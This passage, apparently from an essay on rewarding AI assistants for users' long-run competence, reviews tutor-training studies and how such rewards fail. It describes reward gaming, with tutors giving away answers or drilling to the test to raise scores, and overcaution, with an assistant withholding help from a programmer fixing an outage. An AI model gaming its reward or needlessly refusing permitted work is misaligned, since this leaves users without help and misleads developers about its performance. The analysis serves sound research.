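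In two experiments with 316 and 964 new participants, the accuracy policy reliably improved accuracy. The learning policy produced more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people who reported less enjoyment of demanding thought. In that experiment, it was also no better than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis, which required only that the policy be at least as good as the baseline.

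They blame a weak signal and a lack of help that reliably teaches. The amount of data supports the first explanation. The policy distinguished 64 situations and four kinds of help, for 256 combinations. The 142 people had given 852 unaided answers after receiving help, about three per combination, and each answer was simply right or wrong. For accuracy, there were four times as many answers to learn from, and help affects accuracy immediately.

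**Simulated students.** Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained the EDUARDO tutors using a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the student. They first measured how often the student could solve a mathematics problem on its own. After a dialogue about a related problem, the student tried the original problem again while seeing only its own side of the conversation. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, so a rise from 40 to 55 percent correct gave a reward of 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. The earlier TutorRL left the tutor's words visible during the test, so a tutor could raise its reward just by stating the answer.

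Hiding the tutor's words did not stop the smallest tutor from giving answers away. Without a separate penalty, it gave away the solution in 61 percent of dialogues and achieved a simulated gain of 0.23. With the penalty, it gave away the solution in 31 percent and achieved a gain of 0.25. Macina and colleagues conclude that giving the answer neither helped nor hurt the reward, so training did not discourage it. But this may reflect how Llama behaves more than how teaching works. In the Turkish classrooms described earlier, real pupils who could get answers from an ordinary chatbot did clearly worse on the exam. A simulated student that learns equally well from copying does not have this weakness, which a competence reward is supposed to correct.

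The trained tutors improved on outside benchmarks of teaching quality, but other models scored the benchmarks, and no real student took a test. The student model's parameters never changed, so "learning" meant having useful notes in the conversation.

**Problem sequencing.** The Taipei system chose the difficulty of each pupil's next problem. It estimated the pupil's mastery from signs such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of questions to the chatbot, simulated many possible sequences, and took the first step of the one with the highest predicted performance. Exam scores, which take more effort to collect than these signs, were used to test the policy afterwards, not as its reward. They showed that a policy built on estimated mastery can raise unaided performance by about 0.15 SD, the best result with real learners among these systems.

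### How a competence reward can go wrong

**Teaching to the test.** An assistant rewarded on four-minute debugging problems may learn to drill people on them. The developer should keep other kinds of task, such as the half-day projects, out of the labels and use them only for checking. If a new version gains 0.1 SD on the rewarded problems and 0.02 SD on the reserved ones, most of the gain probably comes from drilling. EDUARDO provides a simulated example. When Macina and colleagues tested the student on the tutored problem instead of a variant, the tutor's gain on variants hardly changed, but an automatic judge preferred its replies to a human teacher's in 56 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent under the full method.

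A reward also leaves out effects that appear after the period it measures. EDUARDO's reward covered one problem at a time, and the share of the largest tutor's moves that asked the student to work independently fell to zero. Good teachers gradually withdraw their support, but students benefit from this over many problems. A label based on six months of use would cover that longer period, provided that the training method could link the label to the gradual withdrawal of support.

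**Needless refusal.** If training rewards only unaided scores, the assistant has an incentive to withhold help even when the programmer only wants to fix an outage. A penalty for giving away solutions suits a mathematics tutor but would make a general assistant much less useful. Withholding help also doesn't guarantee learning, and Adak and colleagues caution that learners don't necessarily benefit when a tutor keeps to a limit on help.

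The reward should therefore also include aided performance. Buçinca and colleagues tried a mixture of the two objectives in their second experiment, and it did at least as well on both objectives as every fixed or random type of help. A developer could instead set a floor, such as rejecting any version that lowers success on urgent tasks by more than one percentage point, and give the code to users who ask for it twice. Helping people notice how they use AI may work better than restricting them. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on the implications of their AI use led people to delegate fewer answers to the assistant and improved their later unaided scores. Rewarding people for relying less on the assistant had no detectable effect on either.

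**Skills that users don't want.** The programmer may want to get better at Python and never think about date formats again. A single competence score would count forgetting date formats as harm, and an assistant trained on that score would keep trying to teach them to her. The developer could ask users in advance which skills they want to build or keep, and give other skills little or no weight.

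If everything is left to users, they may neglect a skill that they or other people depend on. The programmer might not choose to practise checking the assistant's code for security holes, and a doctor might be happy never to read a scan unaided. The developer could keep testing a few such skills and reject versions of the assistant that clearly weaken them, without rewarding versions that improve them. Employers and schools should help choose these skills. Similarly, in education, OpenAI expects no single measure to be the right target and wants educators to guide the trade-offs. It also aims to improve its models based on measured outcomes, so someone will have to decide how much each measure counts.

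A reward model can become inaccurate within months as the assistant, its users and their work change. Training makes this worse by pushing the assistant toward replies that the reward model overrates. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a small number of true outcomes for every new version and period, and checking whether the predictions are right on average. In their test, this check showed that the predicted scores for a deliberately unhelpful version were far too high. However, their "true" outcomes were another language model's ratings, which take seconds to collect, unlike measurements of long-run competence.

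The same check on unaided competence takes more resources. To detect an average error of 0.1 SD with five-item tests, the developer needs about 1,570 people who have used the new version for six months, even if the predictions contain no sampling error. For an error of 0.2 SD, it needs about 390. A smaller check a month or two after release could catch a large early loss, and the developer could then stop using the reward while it waits for the remaining results.
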